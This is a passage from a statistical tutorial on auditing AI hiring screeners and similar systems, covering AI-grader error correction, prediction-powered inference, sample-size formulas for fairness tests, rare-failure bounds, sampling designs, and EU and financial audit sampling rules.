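
- In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of comments from different reviewers of a scientific paper were similar. Its sensitivity was 87% and its specificity 97%.
- *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) had GPT-5.2 choose the better of two chatbot answers in about 55,000 comparisons. It agreed with the human choice 68% of the time, though people's preferences are themselves noisy.
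- In *UDHRBench* (2026), a test about human rights, Grok, Gemini and Fanar missed violations more often than they wrongly flagged compliant answers. ChatGPT did the opposite. Fanar also refused to grade many of the answers that contained violations, so an auditor who dropped its refusals would have undercounted them.

Even a grader that tests well can leave the true violation rate uncertain. GPT-5.4's specificity is based on 91 correct labels out of 94, which is compatible with a true value from 91% to 99%. If the same grader flagged 8% of the screener's reasons, that uncertainty alone would allow a true violation rate from zero to 8%.

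### When the grader is worse on one group

A grader can create a fairness gap that does not exist. Suppose 10% of the screener's reasons are violations in both group A and group B, and the grader's sensitivity is 0.90 for both. Its specificity is 0.98 for group A but 0.92 for group B, perhaps because it misreads foreign qualifications, which are more common in group B. The observed rates are

group A: 0.90 × 0.10 + 0.02 × 0.90 = 10.8%

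group B: 0.90 × 0.10 + 0.08 × 0.90 = 16.2%.

With 1,000 cases from each group, this gap would be highly significant in a standard test (p ≈ 0.0004). The same grader could also hide a real gap. If the true rates were 16% for group A and 10% for group B, the observed rates would be 16.1% and 16.2%.

Correcting each group with its own error rates recovers the true rate of 10% for both. Correcting both with the average specificity of 0.95 gives 6.8% and 13.2%, which widens the false gap. An auditor comparing groups therefore has to measure the grader's errors in each group separately. If the errors are the same in both groups, they only shrink real gaps. For example, with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, a true gap of 10 points appears as 8.5.

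Unequal errors occur in practice. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) estimated label error rates of 13.9% for one group and 27.2% for another in an existing image dataset, though it treats these figures as signs of possible bias rather than direct measurements. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) found that 79% to 97% of an automatic grader's flags were correct, depending on which of six test conditions was used. The reference labels in that comparison came from another AI model, so they may contain errors too.

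In an example from Arawjo, a panel of six AI models graded 860 essays on four topics by students learning English. The panel's agreement with human raters was "substantial" (κ = 0.66). The human raters' grades did not differ significantly between topics (p = 0.47), but the panel's did (p = 0.0002), mainly because it graded essays on one topic too high.

### Correcting many AI labels with a few human ones

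In prediction-powered inference, an AI grades every case and people label a random subsample. The auditor then uses the difference between the AI's labels and the human labels in that subsample to correct the overall result, without having to estimate the AI's sensitivity and specificity.

Suppose the auditor wants to know how many of 2,000 rejected applicants were qualified. The AI grader says 30%. People label 200 of the 2,000, chosen at random, and find that 25% were qualified, while the AI grader had said 31% for the same 200. The AI grader was 6 points too high in the subsample, so the corrected estimate is 30 − 6 = 24%. A refined version uses a weight, λ, between 0 and 1:

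estimate = human rate in subsample + λ × (AI rate in all cases − AI rate in subsample).

With λ = 1, this is 25 + (30 − 31) = 24%, as before. With λ = 0, the auditor ignores the AI grader. The software sets λ from the data, giving the AI labels more weight when they closely track the human labels.

The gain depends on ρ, the correlation between AI and human labels. If people label m of N cases, the estimate is about as precise as one from

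m / [1 − ρ² × (1 − m/N)]

human labels alone. With ρ² = 0.4, the 200 human labels are worth about 313. However many more cases the AI grades, they can never be worth more than 333. Arawjo recommends a ρ² of at least 0.4, and considers a grader below 0.2 not worth using.

In the essay example, Arawjo repeated the correction 300 times, each time with a different random set of 30 human-rated essays per topic. The corrected test found a difference between topics in only 5% of the repeats. Arawjo recommends at least 30 human labels per group. That is the minimum for the method to work properly, and it doesn't guarantee a precise answer. For a rate of 25%, 30 human labels and 970 AI labels with ρ² = 0.4 would give a margin of error of about 12 percentage points.

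The subsample has to be random, and the auditor must not use it to improve the grader. If the auditor rewrites the grader's instructions to fix its mistakes on those 200 applicants, the grader will do better on them than on the other 1,800, and the correction will be too small. The margin of error also has to include the uncertainty in the correction. Subtracting 6 points and then calculating the margin as if people had assigned all 2,000 labels would make the result look far more precise than it is.

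An auditor who cannot draw a random subsample of the audited cases for human labelling may do better with the sensitivity and specificity formula than with prediction-powered inference. Lee and colleagues show that prediction-powered inference can be biased when the human-labelled cases differ from the audited ones, for example because violations are more common among them. The older formula still works despite that difference, as long as the grader's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. The auditor would have to justify that assumption if the human-labelled cases came from another employer or another year.

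Both methods treat the human labels as correct, so any bias in those labels also biases the result. Two people could reduce that risk by each labelling every case without seeing the applicant's group, the AI's label or the other's answers. Their kappa would measure how well they agree about who is qualified.

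## How many cases does an audit need?

Even with perfect labels, 400 applications were too few to show whether the screener met the employer's 0.80 benchmark. Before drawing any cases, an auditor can calculate how many are needed. The number depends on how often the auditor is willing to be wrong, how much results vary from case to case, and the smallest gap the audit should be able to detect.

### Comparing two selection rates

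Suppose the auditor draws n people at random from each of two groups, whose true selection rates are p₁ and p₂. The difference between the two sample rates has a standard error of

SE = √{[p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / n}.

A two-sided test at 5% significance reports a difference when the observed gap is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true gap were exactly 1.96 standard errors, the test would detect it only about half the time, because the observed gap is as likely to fall below the true one as above it. An estimate falls more than 0.84 standard errors below the true value 20% of the time, so for 80% power the true gap has to be 0.84 standard errors larger. Setting the gap equal to (1.96 + 0.84) × SE and solving for n gives

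n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The auditor needs 7.85 × 0.49 / 0.10² ≈ 385 people per group to tell a selection rate of 50% from one of 40%, and 7.85 × 0.0859 / 0.01² ≈ 6,740 per group to tell 5% from 4%. The impact ratio is 0.80 in both cases, but the second gap is a tenth as large. Because the formula divides by the square of the gap, this alone would multiply the sample by 100, but the smaller variance at low rates limits the increase to about 17.5 times. The auditor therefore needs a rough idea of the tool's selection rate before planning a test of the impact ratio.

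The first factor in the formula reflects the error rates. Raising the power from 80% to 90% replaces 0.84 with 1.28 and increases the sample size by about a third. The formula also assumes that the cases are independent, which fails if, for example, the same people apply several times.

The auditor can check fewer cases if the claim covers only the screener's log for one year. If the log has N people per group, the number needed per group falls from n to 1 / (1/n + 1/N). For 10,000 women and 10,000 men, this reduces 6,740 per group to about 4,030. A claim about next year's applicants still requires 6,740 per group.

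### Groups of different sizes

Singh and colleagues extend the formula to unequal groups and to the common fairness metrics. The total number of cases is

(1.96 + 0.84)² × [σ₁²/w + σ₂²/(1 − w)] / (gap − tolerance)²,

where w is the first group's share of the sample and σ² is the variance that one case contributes, which for selection rates is p(1 − p). Their test looks for a gap in one direction only, so 1.64 would be enough in place of 1.96 for a 5% false-alarm rate. Their sample sizes are about a quarter larger than they need to be.

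An auditor needs the fewest people when sampling each group in proportion to its standard deviation (σ). For rates of 50% and 40%, that means an almost equal split and about 770 people in all. If the second group makes up only 10% of applicants and the auditor samples the whole pool at random, the total rises to about 2,100. The auditor needs at least 189 people from the smaller group, no matter how many come from the larger one.

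The tutorial uses the example of a model that predicts whether people in an American survey earn more than $50,000. Black people made up about 7% of the data, and the model made a positive prediction for 35% of them and 44% of white people. Detecting that gap requires 855 people if the sample is split between the two groups in the best proportion. By the same formula, a simple random sample would require more than 3,000.

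The number of cases needed also depends on the test. *FairTree* (2026) simulated audits that looked for a difference in a model's errors between two groups. With 500 cases, a "fluctuation test" had high power even when the minority made up only 20% of the sample, while a test based on reshuffling the data had low power at every minority share. An auditor using an unusual test should simulate its power instead of relying on the standard formula.

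### Why error rates need more people

Only qualified applicants count towards a true positive rate. Suppose the auditor wants to detect a difference between true positive rates of 80% in group A and 70% in group B. The formula gives 291 qualified applicants per group. If half of group A and 30% of group B are qualified, as in the earlier two-group example, the auditor has to draw about 580 applications from group A and 970 from group B. Somebody must judge whether each of these 1,550 applicants is qualified, because the log doesn't record it.

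Only unqualified applicants count toward false positive rates. Detecting a difference between rates of 20% and 30% also takes 291 unqualified applicants per group, but they are easier to find in group B, where 70% of applicants are unqualified. The auditor would need about 580 applications from group A and 420 from group B.

Singh and colleagues account for this by dividing the variance of a true positive rate by the share of people who are qualified. In the income example, the test of true positive rates needs 1,379 people, even though the gap to detect is larger than the gap in selection rates (11 points versus 9). If the gaps were equal, the test of true positive rates would need more than twice as many people as the test of selection rates.

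To test precision, the auditor can sample selected applicants directly from the log. In the tutorial's table, the formula for the variance of precision has the true positive rate where precision should be, apparently a misprint. The variance should be precision × (1 − precision), divided by the selection rate.

Errors in the labels further increase the number of cases an audit needs. With the AI grader that shrank a true gap of 10 points to 8.5, an audit needs roughly 40% more cases to detect the gap.

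### Violation tests and compliance tests

To test an impact ratio against a tolerance of 0.80, the auditor can use the same reasoning on the logarithm of the ratio. If R = p₂/p₁ is the true ratio, the number per group is

n = (1.64 + 0.84)² × [(1 − p₁)/p₁ + (1 − p₂)/p₂] / [ln R − ln 0.80]².

The formula works for both violation and compliance tests. If a screener selects 30% of men and 21% of women, the true ratio is 0.70, and a violation test needs about 2,110 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the violation. For a compliance test, the number depends on how far the tool's ratio is above the tolerance.

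| True selection rates | True ratio | Cases per group for an 80% chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 1.00 | 250 |
| 50% and 45% | 0.90 | 990 |
| 50% and 42.5% | 0.85 | 3,960 |
| 30% and 30% | 1.00 | 580 |
| 30% and 27% | 0.90 | 2,240 |
| 5% and 5% | 1.00 | 4,720 |
| 5% and 4.5% | 0.90 | 17,900 |

A tool with a true ratio of exactly 0.80 has a 5% chance of passing, no matter how many cases the auditor checks. A company that expects a compliance test should therefore aim for a ratio well above the tolerance.

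With a small sample, almost every tool passes a violation test, but almost none would pass a compliance test. The next table compares a screener that selects 30% of men and 30% of women with one that selects 30% of men and 21% of women.

| Cases per group | Violation test clears the equal tool | Violation test clears the 0.70 tool | Compliance test clears the equal tool | Compliance test clears the 0.70 tool |
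|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 99% | 90% | 18% | 2% |
| 200 | over 99% | 81% | 43% | 1% |
| 1,000 | over 99% | 47% | 95% | under 1% |
| 5,000 | over 99% | 1% | over 99% | under 1% |

An auditor can run both tests on the same sample. Huang and Hooker (2026), in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, propose three verdicts based on a 90% confidence interval, which leaves out 5% at each end. The tool passes if the whole interval is within the tolerance and fails if the whole interval is outside it. Otherwise the verdict is "insufficient information", which does not count as a pass. For the screener, the 90% interval from the first 400 applications is 0.57 to 0.99, which includes 0.80, so the auditor would need more data.

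Huang and Hooker also set an upper limit of 1.25, so that a tool can't pass by favouring the other group. With 250 cases per group and selection rates of 50% in both, adding this limit lowers the chance of passing from 80% to about 60%, because the interval can now cross either limit. Restoring it to 80% takes about 345 cases per group. Their sample-size formula accounts for only one limit at a time, so it underestimates the cases needed for tools near the middle of the range.

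Auditors who don't know the variance in advance can estimate it from a pilot study. To find the required sample size, Huang and Hooker multiply the pilot's size by its squared standard error and by (1.64 + 0.84)², then divide by the squared distance between the expected result and the tolerance. If the 400 applications serve as the pilot, their standard error on the log scale is 0.17. The auditor would then need about 5,150 applications in total to show that a true ratio of 0.90 exceeds 0.80.

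More data cannot settle a dispute over how large a difference an audit should tolerate. Huang and Hooker compared the prices that 34 car insurers across Illinois quoted in mostly minority neighbourhoods and in mostly white neighbourhoods of similar risk. To pass, an insurer needed both a price ratio between 0.80 and 1.25 and a price gap of at most 5% of the average price. All 34 failed, but at least two, whose prices were 9% to 10% higher in minority neighbourhoods, comfortably met the ratio requirement and failed only on the gap.

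### Who should bear the burden of proof?

Singh and colleagues recommend the violation test for external audits, because a positive result shows the model is unfair. They suggest that internal auditors may prefer the reverse. Huang and Hooker want regulators to use compliance tests, because the company controls the system and should have to show it is fair.

Incentives support Huang and Hooker's position. A company benefits from giving the auditor as little data as possible under a violation test, whereas a company with a fair tool benefits from providing more under a compliance test. They also object that a significance test will flag even a trivial gap with enough data, which is true of tests that tolerate no gap but not of a violation test with a tolerance of 0.80.

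Small employers are the main difficulty for compliance tests. An employer with 100 male and 100 female applicants a year has only a 27% chance of passing, even if its tool selects 30% of each group, so failing would be weak evidence that the tool is biased. Raising that chance to 80% would take almost six years of applications, and the vendor would probably have changed the model by then.

Under American employment law, the person who complains bears the first burden of proof. An employer who shows that a practice does not cause the disparity need not defend it as a business necessity, according to the statute as quoted in *Testing the Fairness-Accuracy Improvability of Algorithms* (2024). Evidence from a compliance test might help an employer show this, but a ratio above 0.80 does not legally prove that there is no disparate impact. The burden has changed over time, and *The Legal Duty to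 Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) describes how the Supreme Court's *Atonio* decision made these cases much harder for plaintiffs to win, partly by requiring more from those who argued that a less discriminatory practice was available.

The best choice depends on what people will do with the finding. A regulator who wants to fine an employer should have to show a violation, since a small sample is not evidence of wrongdoing. An employer who wants to advertise that its tool passed an independent audit is making its own claim, and a compliance test is the right way to check it. The same audit can serve both purposes if the plan sets out all three verdicts.

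### When more cases make the finding worse

If an audit's statistical model is wrong, a larger sample can also make the audit more likely to flag a fair system. *A fairness threshold is not a portable standard* (2026) simulated audits of decisions about people in different parts of a city. All of the simulated systems were fair, but in some audits the statistical model of a fair system left out a legitimate reason for decisions to vary between places. Those audits wrongly flagged 11% of systems when they used 400 cases, 16% with 800 and 21% with 1,600. With the correct model, the rate stayed near 5% at every sample size.

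The same thing can happen if the auditor pools applications for different jobs, as in the earlier example where most women applied for the more competitive job. Checking more applications would make the auditor more confident in a violation that does not exist. The auditor should decide which differences are legitimate before calculating the sample size.

Auditors often use regression to allow for legitimate differences, but the usual formula for its standard errors can lead them to plan the wrong sample size. That formula assumes random noise in each output, while many pricing and screening tools always give the same output for the same input. For the Illinois insurers, Huang and Hooker found that a more suitable formula gave standard errors between 0.69 and 1.78 times the usual ones. Since the sample size depends on the square of the standard error, an auditor would have needed between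 half and three times as many cases as calculated with the usual formula. The simple comparison of two selection rates avoids this problem because its standard error already reflects the random sampling of people.

### Rare failures

For serious failures, the auditor usually wants to show that a single rate is below a limit. Suppose the screener writes a summary of each applicant, and a failure is a summary that invents a criminal conviction. If the true failure rate is p, the chance that n random summaries contain no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. To support a rate below 1% with 95% confidence, the auditor needs a sample in which a tool that failed 1% of the time would have at most a 5% chance of showing no failures:

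0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 = 298.1.

The auditor therefore needs 299 summaries without a failure. For a low failure rate p, the number needed is close to 3/p, which statisticians call the rule of three. Conversely, a tester who tries a tool 20 times and sees no failures can rule out only failure rates above about 14%.

This is a compliance test, so good tools can fail it. The auditor can make that less likely by allowing one failure in a larger sample. The condition becomes

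0.99ⁿ + n × 0.01 × 0.99ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 0.05,

which requires 473 summaries.

| True failure rate | Chance of passing with 299 cases and no failures allowed | Chance of passing with 473 cases and one failure allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 5% |
| 0.5% | 22% | 32% |
| 0.1% | 74% | 92% |

The auditor has to choose between these rules before starting. Someone who plans on 299 cases, finds a failure and then extends the sample to 473 has more than a 5% chance of a false pass.

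Both rules assume the grader detects every failure. If an AI grader detects 90% of them, the auditor needs 332 cases without a failure instead of 299. If it detects only a fifth, as one grader did for a deployed transaction agent, the auditor needs about 1,500. False flags are easier to handle, because a person can check the few summaries that the grader flags.

A rate below 1% may still be far too high, because the screener handles 20,000 applications a year and could invent almost 200 convictions at that rate. To support a rate below one in 1,000, an auditor needs about 3,000 cases without a failure, and to support a rate below one in a million, about three million. Even if the auditor checked all 20,000 summaries and found no failures, the result would support only a rate below about one in 6,700 for future applicants.

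Random sampling alone can't show that very rare, severe harms are rare enough. Auditors can also search for failures deliberately, for example by writing résumés likely to confuse the model. This can prove that a failure is possible, but it does not measure how often the failure occurs in ordinary use.

An auditor can also test the safeguards separately. If the model invents a conviction in fewer than one in 1,000 summaries, and a human reviewer misses fewer than one in 1,000 of those, then fewer than one in a million summaries would reach a recruiter with an invented conviction. The auditor could test each step with about 3,000 cases. The reviewer's cases would have to be realistic invented convictions like those the model produces. If they are too easy to spot, the test will underestimate how many the reviewer misses.

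### What official guidance requires

Miller (2024) complained in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* that research on AI evaluations had largely ignored how other sciences plan and analyse experiments. Official guidance has begun to address this. In January 2026 NIST, the US standards agency, released a draft guide to automated tests of language models, announced in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. Executive Gov reports that the draft recommends confidence intervals or standard errors and warns against claims that go beyond what a benchmark covers.

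NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* separates accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider range of similar questions. The difference affects whether an auditor should add tasks or repeat them. The steady and erratic agents from earlier both succeed 90% of the time. On 100 random tasks with one run each, the margin of error for the wider range is about 6 points for both. Running each task five times reduces it to under 3 points for the erratic agent. The steady agent's margin doesn't change, because it gets the same result each time it repeats a task, so the auditor needs new tasks to reduce it.

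The most direct advice on sample size comes from *Best Practice* (2026), by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. *Best Practice* advises outside evaluators to use power analysis to choose the number of test items where possible, run each item several times and report uncertainty. It sets no minimum sample size or power, and advises evaluators to balance power against cost. It does not cover tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, which many fairness and safety audits need. NIST's newer work includes the draft *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), open for comment until 22 February. "SI", for "super intelligence", is the US government's new term for AI.

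The network also advises evaluators who adjust their prompts or settings to hold back some items for the final test, typically 20% to 30% of the total. It calls this a rule of thumb and says the absolute number of items matters more. An auditor who needs 299 cases for a zero-failure test and holds back a quarter of the items for it has to start with about 1,200.

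## Which cases should be drawn?

The sample-size formulas assume that the auditor draws at random from the whole population the claim covers. In practice the auditor draws from a sampling frame, the actual list of cases, which may leave some out. A random draw from such a list provides little evidence about the missing cases.

### When the list is wrong

Suppose 10,000 men and 10,000 women start an online application, but the form turns away anyone with an employment gap of more than a year. It stops 2,000 men and 4,000 women, and the log records only completed applications. The screener then passes 3,000 of the remaining 8,000 men (37.5%) and 2,100 of the remaining 6,000 women (35%). A random sample from the log would show an impact ratio near 0.93. Among everyone who started an application, the rates are 30% and 21%, and the ratio is 0.70. An employer can defend the higher figure only if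 it claims that the screener, rather than the whole hiring process, is fair.

A frame that covers only one month can make the ratio of women's pass rate to men's look higher or lower than it is for the whole year. Suppose the screener passes 30% of men all year, but its pass rate for women falls from 25.5% to 21% when the vendor changes the model in September. If applications arrive evenly, the ratio for the year is 0.80, but a sample from March would give about 0.85 and one from October about 0.70. Likewise, auditors can't tell from a frame of warehouse jobs how the screener treats applicants for office jobs.

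Adding more cases does not solve these problems. *ASSERT* (2026) describes a way to audit generative AI with simulated users, but extra transcripts narrow the uncertainty interval only for the kind of conversation that the test design produces. The paper therefore calls for a separate argument to connect such results to real users.

When financial auditors suspect that a list omits items, PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the American standard for sampling in audits of public companies, requires them to sample from a source that includes those items. To look for unrecorded sales, for example, they start from shipping documents and check whether each shipment appears in the accounts. An auditor of the screener could start from the web server's record of people who opened the form and check whether a sample of them appear in the log.

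### Four ways to draw

| Design | How the auditor draws | Advantage | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random | Gives every application the same chance | Easy to explain and repeat | Few cases from small groups |
| Stratified | Divides the list into groups (strata) and draws at random within each | Enough cases from every stratum | Requires each applicant's stratum in advance |
| Clustered | Draws jobs at random, then applications within those jobs | Less work, because the auditor studies fewer sets of job requirements | Applications for the same job tend to have similar results |
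| Risk-based | Draws more heavily where failures seem likely | Finds more failures | Overstates the failure rate if the auditor ignores how the cases were chosen |

To stratify a test of an AI product, *Statistical Confidence in Functional Correctness* (2026) recommends asking an expert which characteristics might affect the system's behaviour, finding each stratum's real share of the population, and then drawing cases at random within each stratum.

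Stratifying in proportion to each group's share of cases often improves precision less than people expect. If half the applications are for jobs where the screener selects 50% and half are for jobs where it selects 20%, stratifying by job type reduces the variance of the estimated overall selection rate by about 10%. The larger benefit is that the auditor can decide how many cases to draw from a small group.

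### Oversampling and reweighting

A group that makes up 2% of 20,000 applicants has 400 members. A random sample of 1,000 applicants would contain about 20 of them, though the number could easily be 12 or 28 by chance. If the screener selects 20% of the group, an estimate of that rate from 20 members has a margin of error of about 17 percentage points.

The auditor can instead draw 200 people from the group and 800 from everyone else, which reduces the margin to about 4 points. The sample then over-represents the small group, so the auditor weights each case by the number of applicants it stands for.

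| | Small group | Everyone else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 400 | 19,600 | 20,000 |
| Cases drawn | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |
| Weight | 2 | 24.5 | |
| Selected in the sample | 40 (20%) | 240 (30%) | 280 (28%) |
| Selected after weighting | 80 | 5,880 | 5,960 (29.8%) |

The general formula, which *CleanScore* (2026) uses for audits of AI benchmarks, is

overall rate = Σ (N_h / N) × rate in stratum h,

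where N_h is the number of cases in stratum h and N the number in the population. Here it gives 0.02 × 20% + 0.98 × 30% = 29.8%. Oversampling raises the margin of error on this overall rate only slightly, from 2.8 to 3.1 points.

The auditor doesn't need the weights to compare the two groups, because each rate comes from a random sample of its own group. The ratio is 20 / 30 = 0.67 with or without the weights. In their simulated fairness audits, Goyal and colleagues draw every sample equally from two groups, whatever the groups' shares of the population.

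Weights are essential when the auditor samples cases by outcome. If an auditor draws 100 selected and 100 rejected applicants from each group, the unweighted selection rate is 50% in every group and the impact ratio is 1, regardless of the tool's actual selection rates.

Very unequal weights can make an estimate unstable. *The AI Disclosure Paradox* (2026), a study of what companies disclose about AI, includes a check of AI-made labels on a pilot set of 2,000 passages. People checked 120 of the 223 passages that the AI labelled positive, but only 59 of the 1,740 that had received no positive vote. One mistake among those 59 would represent about 29 passages in the pilot. The researchers recorded each case's chance of selection, which is needed to calculate the weights later.

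Risk-based samples also need to be weighted. Suppose the auditor checks all 300 applications that led to a complaint and finds 60 wrong decisions, then checks a random 500 of the other 19,700 and finds 10. The pooled error rate is 70 / 800, or almost 9%. The weighted estimate is 60 + 0.02 × 19,700 = 454 wrong decisions, or 2.3% of all applications. If the auditor had checked only the complaints, they could not have estimated an overall rate.

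### Why similar cases carry less information

Suppose the auditor draws 50 jobs at random and 20 applications from each. An easy job raises the chances of everyone who applied for it, so the 20 results are partly repetitive. The within-job correlation, ρ, is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between jobs. With B applications per job, clustering multiplies the variance of the selection rate by approximately

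design effect = 1 + (B − 1) × ρ.

For ρ = 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95, so the 1,000 applications carry about as much information as 1,000 / 1.95 ≈ 510 independent ones. Spreading the same 1,000 applications over 100 jobs raises this figure to about 690, while drawing them from only 10 jobs lowers it to about 170. Drawing more applications from the same 50 jobs can never raise the figure above 50 / 0.05 = 1,000.

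Real design effects can be much larger. Miller calculated standard errors for DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. The correct standard error was three times the one that treats the questions as independent, so the questions carried about as much information as 1,000 independent ones.

With few clusters, the interval needs a further correction. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, recommends adjusting for the number of clusters as well as the design effect. A 95% interval then extends 2.78 standard errors either side of the estimate for five jobs and 2.01 for 50, instead of the usual 1.96. Anglin also notes that the right method depends on where people will apply the result. If the claim covers only these 50 jobs, they are strata rather than clusters, and the choice of jobs adds no uncertainty.

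A sample's effective size depends on the question being asked. In one experiment in *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026), the same 1,000 clustered rows gave as much information as about 217 independent ones for a question about the median and 621 for one about the 95th percentile. The screener's figure of 510 applies to the overall selection rate. A comparison of men and women may lose much less precision if both applied for the same jobs, because an easy job raises both groups' rates and the effect partly cancels out. The auditor should therefore calculate the standard error of the impact ratio itself, treating each job as a unit.

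### More cases or more runs?

An auditor who tests a system directly can spend the budget on new cases or on repeating old ones. If the auditor runs each of N cases R times, the variance of the average result is

(1/N) × (σ_b² + μ_w/R),

where σ_b² is the variance between cases in their chance of success and μ_w is the average variance between runs of the same case. More cases reduce both terms, while more runs reduce only the second. Even unlimited repeats can divide the variance by at most 1 + μ_w/σ_b².

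Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured this limit for 16 models on 99 programming problems, running each model five times on each problem. On average, a model got the same result in all five runs on 80% of the problems. The median limit was 1.34, so endless repeats would narrow the typical interval by 14%, as much as adding 34% more problems would. For the model that benefited most, endless repeats would narrow the interval by 23%.

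Treating repeats as new cases makes a result look too certain. Zhou and colleagues found that treating 495 runs as independent gave an interval about half as wide as it should be for a claim about new problems. With correct intervals, the data could not separate 12 of the 15 adjacent pairs in the ranking. For a claim about the 99 tested problems alone, the same interval was about twice as wide as necessary, because the choice of problems then adds no uncertainty.

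Repeats make more sense when new cases are expensive. If preparing a case costs c_p and one run costs c_g, the most precise result for a given budget comes from

R = √[(μ_w × c_p) / (σ_b² × c_g)].

Suppose it costs $10 of a person's time to judge whether an applicant is qualified, and 10 cents to run the screener once. If μ_w/σ_b² is 0.28, as it was for the programming problems, the best number of runs per case is √(0.28 × 100) ≈ 5. If preparing a case costs only four times as much as a run, one run is enough.

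The programming study used a temperature of 0.3, which keeps a model's answers fairly uniform. Repeats would help more with a more variable system. In a hypothetical example from Miller, where success rates are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, repeats can remove up to two thirds of the variance. But differences between questions often matter more. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026), they made up about 80% of the variance in a test of general knowledge, and the budget rule was to use every available question before trying new wordings.

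Measuring consistency requires at least two runs, whatever the costs, and Zhou and colleagues suggest a pilot with two or three. But a claim about last year's decisions needs no repeat runs for precision, because the log already contains the decision each applicant received.

### The European sampling rules

The most detailed legal rules on sampling in audits of this kind are in Article 12 of the European Commission's regulation on very large online platforms. Auditors must choose the sample size and sampling method to minimise detection risk, "without interference by the audited provider". Their choice must ensure that the data are representative and, "as appropriate", take account of six matters. The regulation does not cover hiring tools, but the right-hand column shows how an auditor could apply it to the screener.

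| What the auditor must consider | For the screener |
|---|---|
| Whether the sample represents the audited period | Draw from every month |
| Relevant changes to the service | Draw before and after the September model change |
| Relevant changes in its context | Check whether layoffs elsewhere changed who applied |
| Features of algorithmic systems, including personalisation based on profiling | Cover every job with its own settings or cut-off |
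| Other relevant characteristics or divisions of the data | Cover each job type and file format |
| Concerns about particular groups, such as minors, vulnerable groups and minorities | Oversample groups that are small or at particular risk |

The audited period normally starts when the previous one ended, so an auditor can't leave out a month with unfavorable results. Auditors must justify the sample size and the sampling method in the audit report.

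Under Recital 33, which explains the article, auditors may use sampling for efficiency and proportionality. They should minimise the risk of reaching a different conclusion from the one they would reach by examining everything. They should also consider the full scope of the audit and any changes to the service during the period. Where a system personalises its results, they should, for example, either sample from the resulting user cohorts or state the margin of error and explain why it is acceptable.

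These rules set no minimum sample size, confidence level or largest acceptable margin of error, and they don't explicitly require random selection. They also don't define "representative". A sample that mirrors the population will contain few members of a small minority. Oversampling the minority and weighting the results would cover it well while still reflecting the population, but the article doesn't mention this method.

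The "or" in the recital could also cause problems. The margin of error measures only chance variation within the sampling frame, so it doesn't account for a cohort that the frame leaves out. The company may not interfere with the sampling, but it usually supplies the list the auditor samples from. An auditor can depend less on the company by tracing cases from an outside source and by drawing the sample after the company has finalized the model.

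### How auditors have sampled platforms

*Doing Audits Right?* (Sekwenz, Gsenger and colleagues, 2025) compared platforms' own risk assessments with the first round of independent audit reports. EY's reports gave the clearest sampling rule. EY drew 25 items if there were more than 250 occurrences, and otherwise 10% of the occurrences, with a minimum of five. If a sample of 25 contained an exception, EY tested at least 15 more items.

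Such samples can support only weak claims about failure rates. Finding no failures in 25 random items rules out failure rates above about 11%, with 95% confidence. If an auditor also passes systems that have one failure in the first 25 items and none in the next 15, the chance of passing a system with a failure rate of about 11% rises from 5% to almost 8%. In a population of 50, a sample of five would contain no failures 7% of the time even if 20 of the 50 items were failures. Small samples are easier to defend when a control works the same way every time, such as a button that every user sees, and when auditors have other evidence.

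Other auditors disclosed less. Sekwenz and colleagues found that KPMG mostly used random samples whose size increased with risk, while Deloitte used both statistical and judgement-based sampling but did not name the mathematical models behind its sample sizes. Deloitte's report on the retailer Zalando describes testing whether 16 notices received replies within a 30-day limit. Even if every reply in a random sample of 16 were on time, up to 17% of all replies could still be late.

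Among the platforms' own assessments, Sekwenz and colleagues single out Snapchat's for good practice. It describes daily random samples and a 5-point margin of error. TikTok looked for election misinformation by targeting popular videos and major events. This may find serious cases quickly but cannot show how common they are.

Sekwenz and colleagues propose matching the sample to each risk. For election misinformation, auditors would draw several samples before the vote, in every relevant language. They could sample illegal content both before and after moderation, because a sample taken only afterward would miss the posts the platform removed. At least two people would label each item using a codebook for that risk, and a panel of experts would settle disagreements.

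Timing also matters because posts disappear. Sekwenz and colleagues cite research on Twitter in which about 2% of posts became unavailable each month, so an auditor who waits a year will miss many of them. Using many risk-specific strata can leave too few cases in each. Three content types, 24 languages and 12 months make 864 combinations, so a sample of 1,000 would contain about one case from each on average.

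### What transfers from financial audit

Ireland's audit regulator publishes a national version of the international sampling standard, ISA 530. Several rules in IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 530 Audit Sampling* (2022) suit AI audits well:

- Every item in the population must have a chance of selection, and auditors must gather evidence that the population is complete.
- Results from one stratum apply only to that stratum.
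- A block of consecutive items is rarely a valid basis for conclusions about the whole population, because neighbouring items tend to be alike.
- An auditor who wants to dismiss a failure as a one-off needs a high degree of certainty that it does not represent the rest. A vendor's assurance that an error was "a glitch" would not be enough.

The rule on missing records may be the most useful. IAASA requires auditors to count a selected item as a failure if they cannot check it by any suitable method. Suppose an auditor draws 1,000 applications, finds 20 wrong decisions, and learns that the employer has lost 30 of the résumés. Leaving those 30 out gives an error rate of 2.1%, while counting them as failures gives 5%. The higher figure probably overstates the true error rate, but the rule removes any advantage the employer could gain by losing records.

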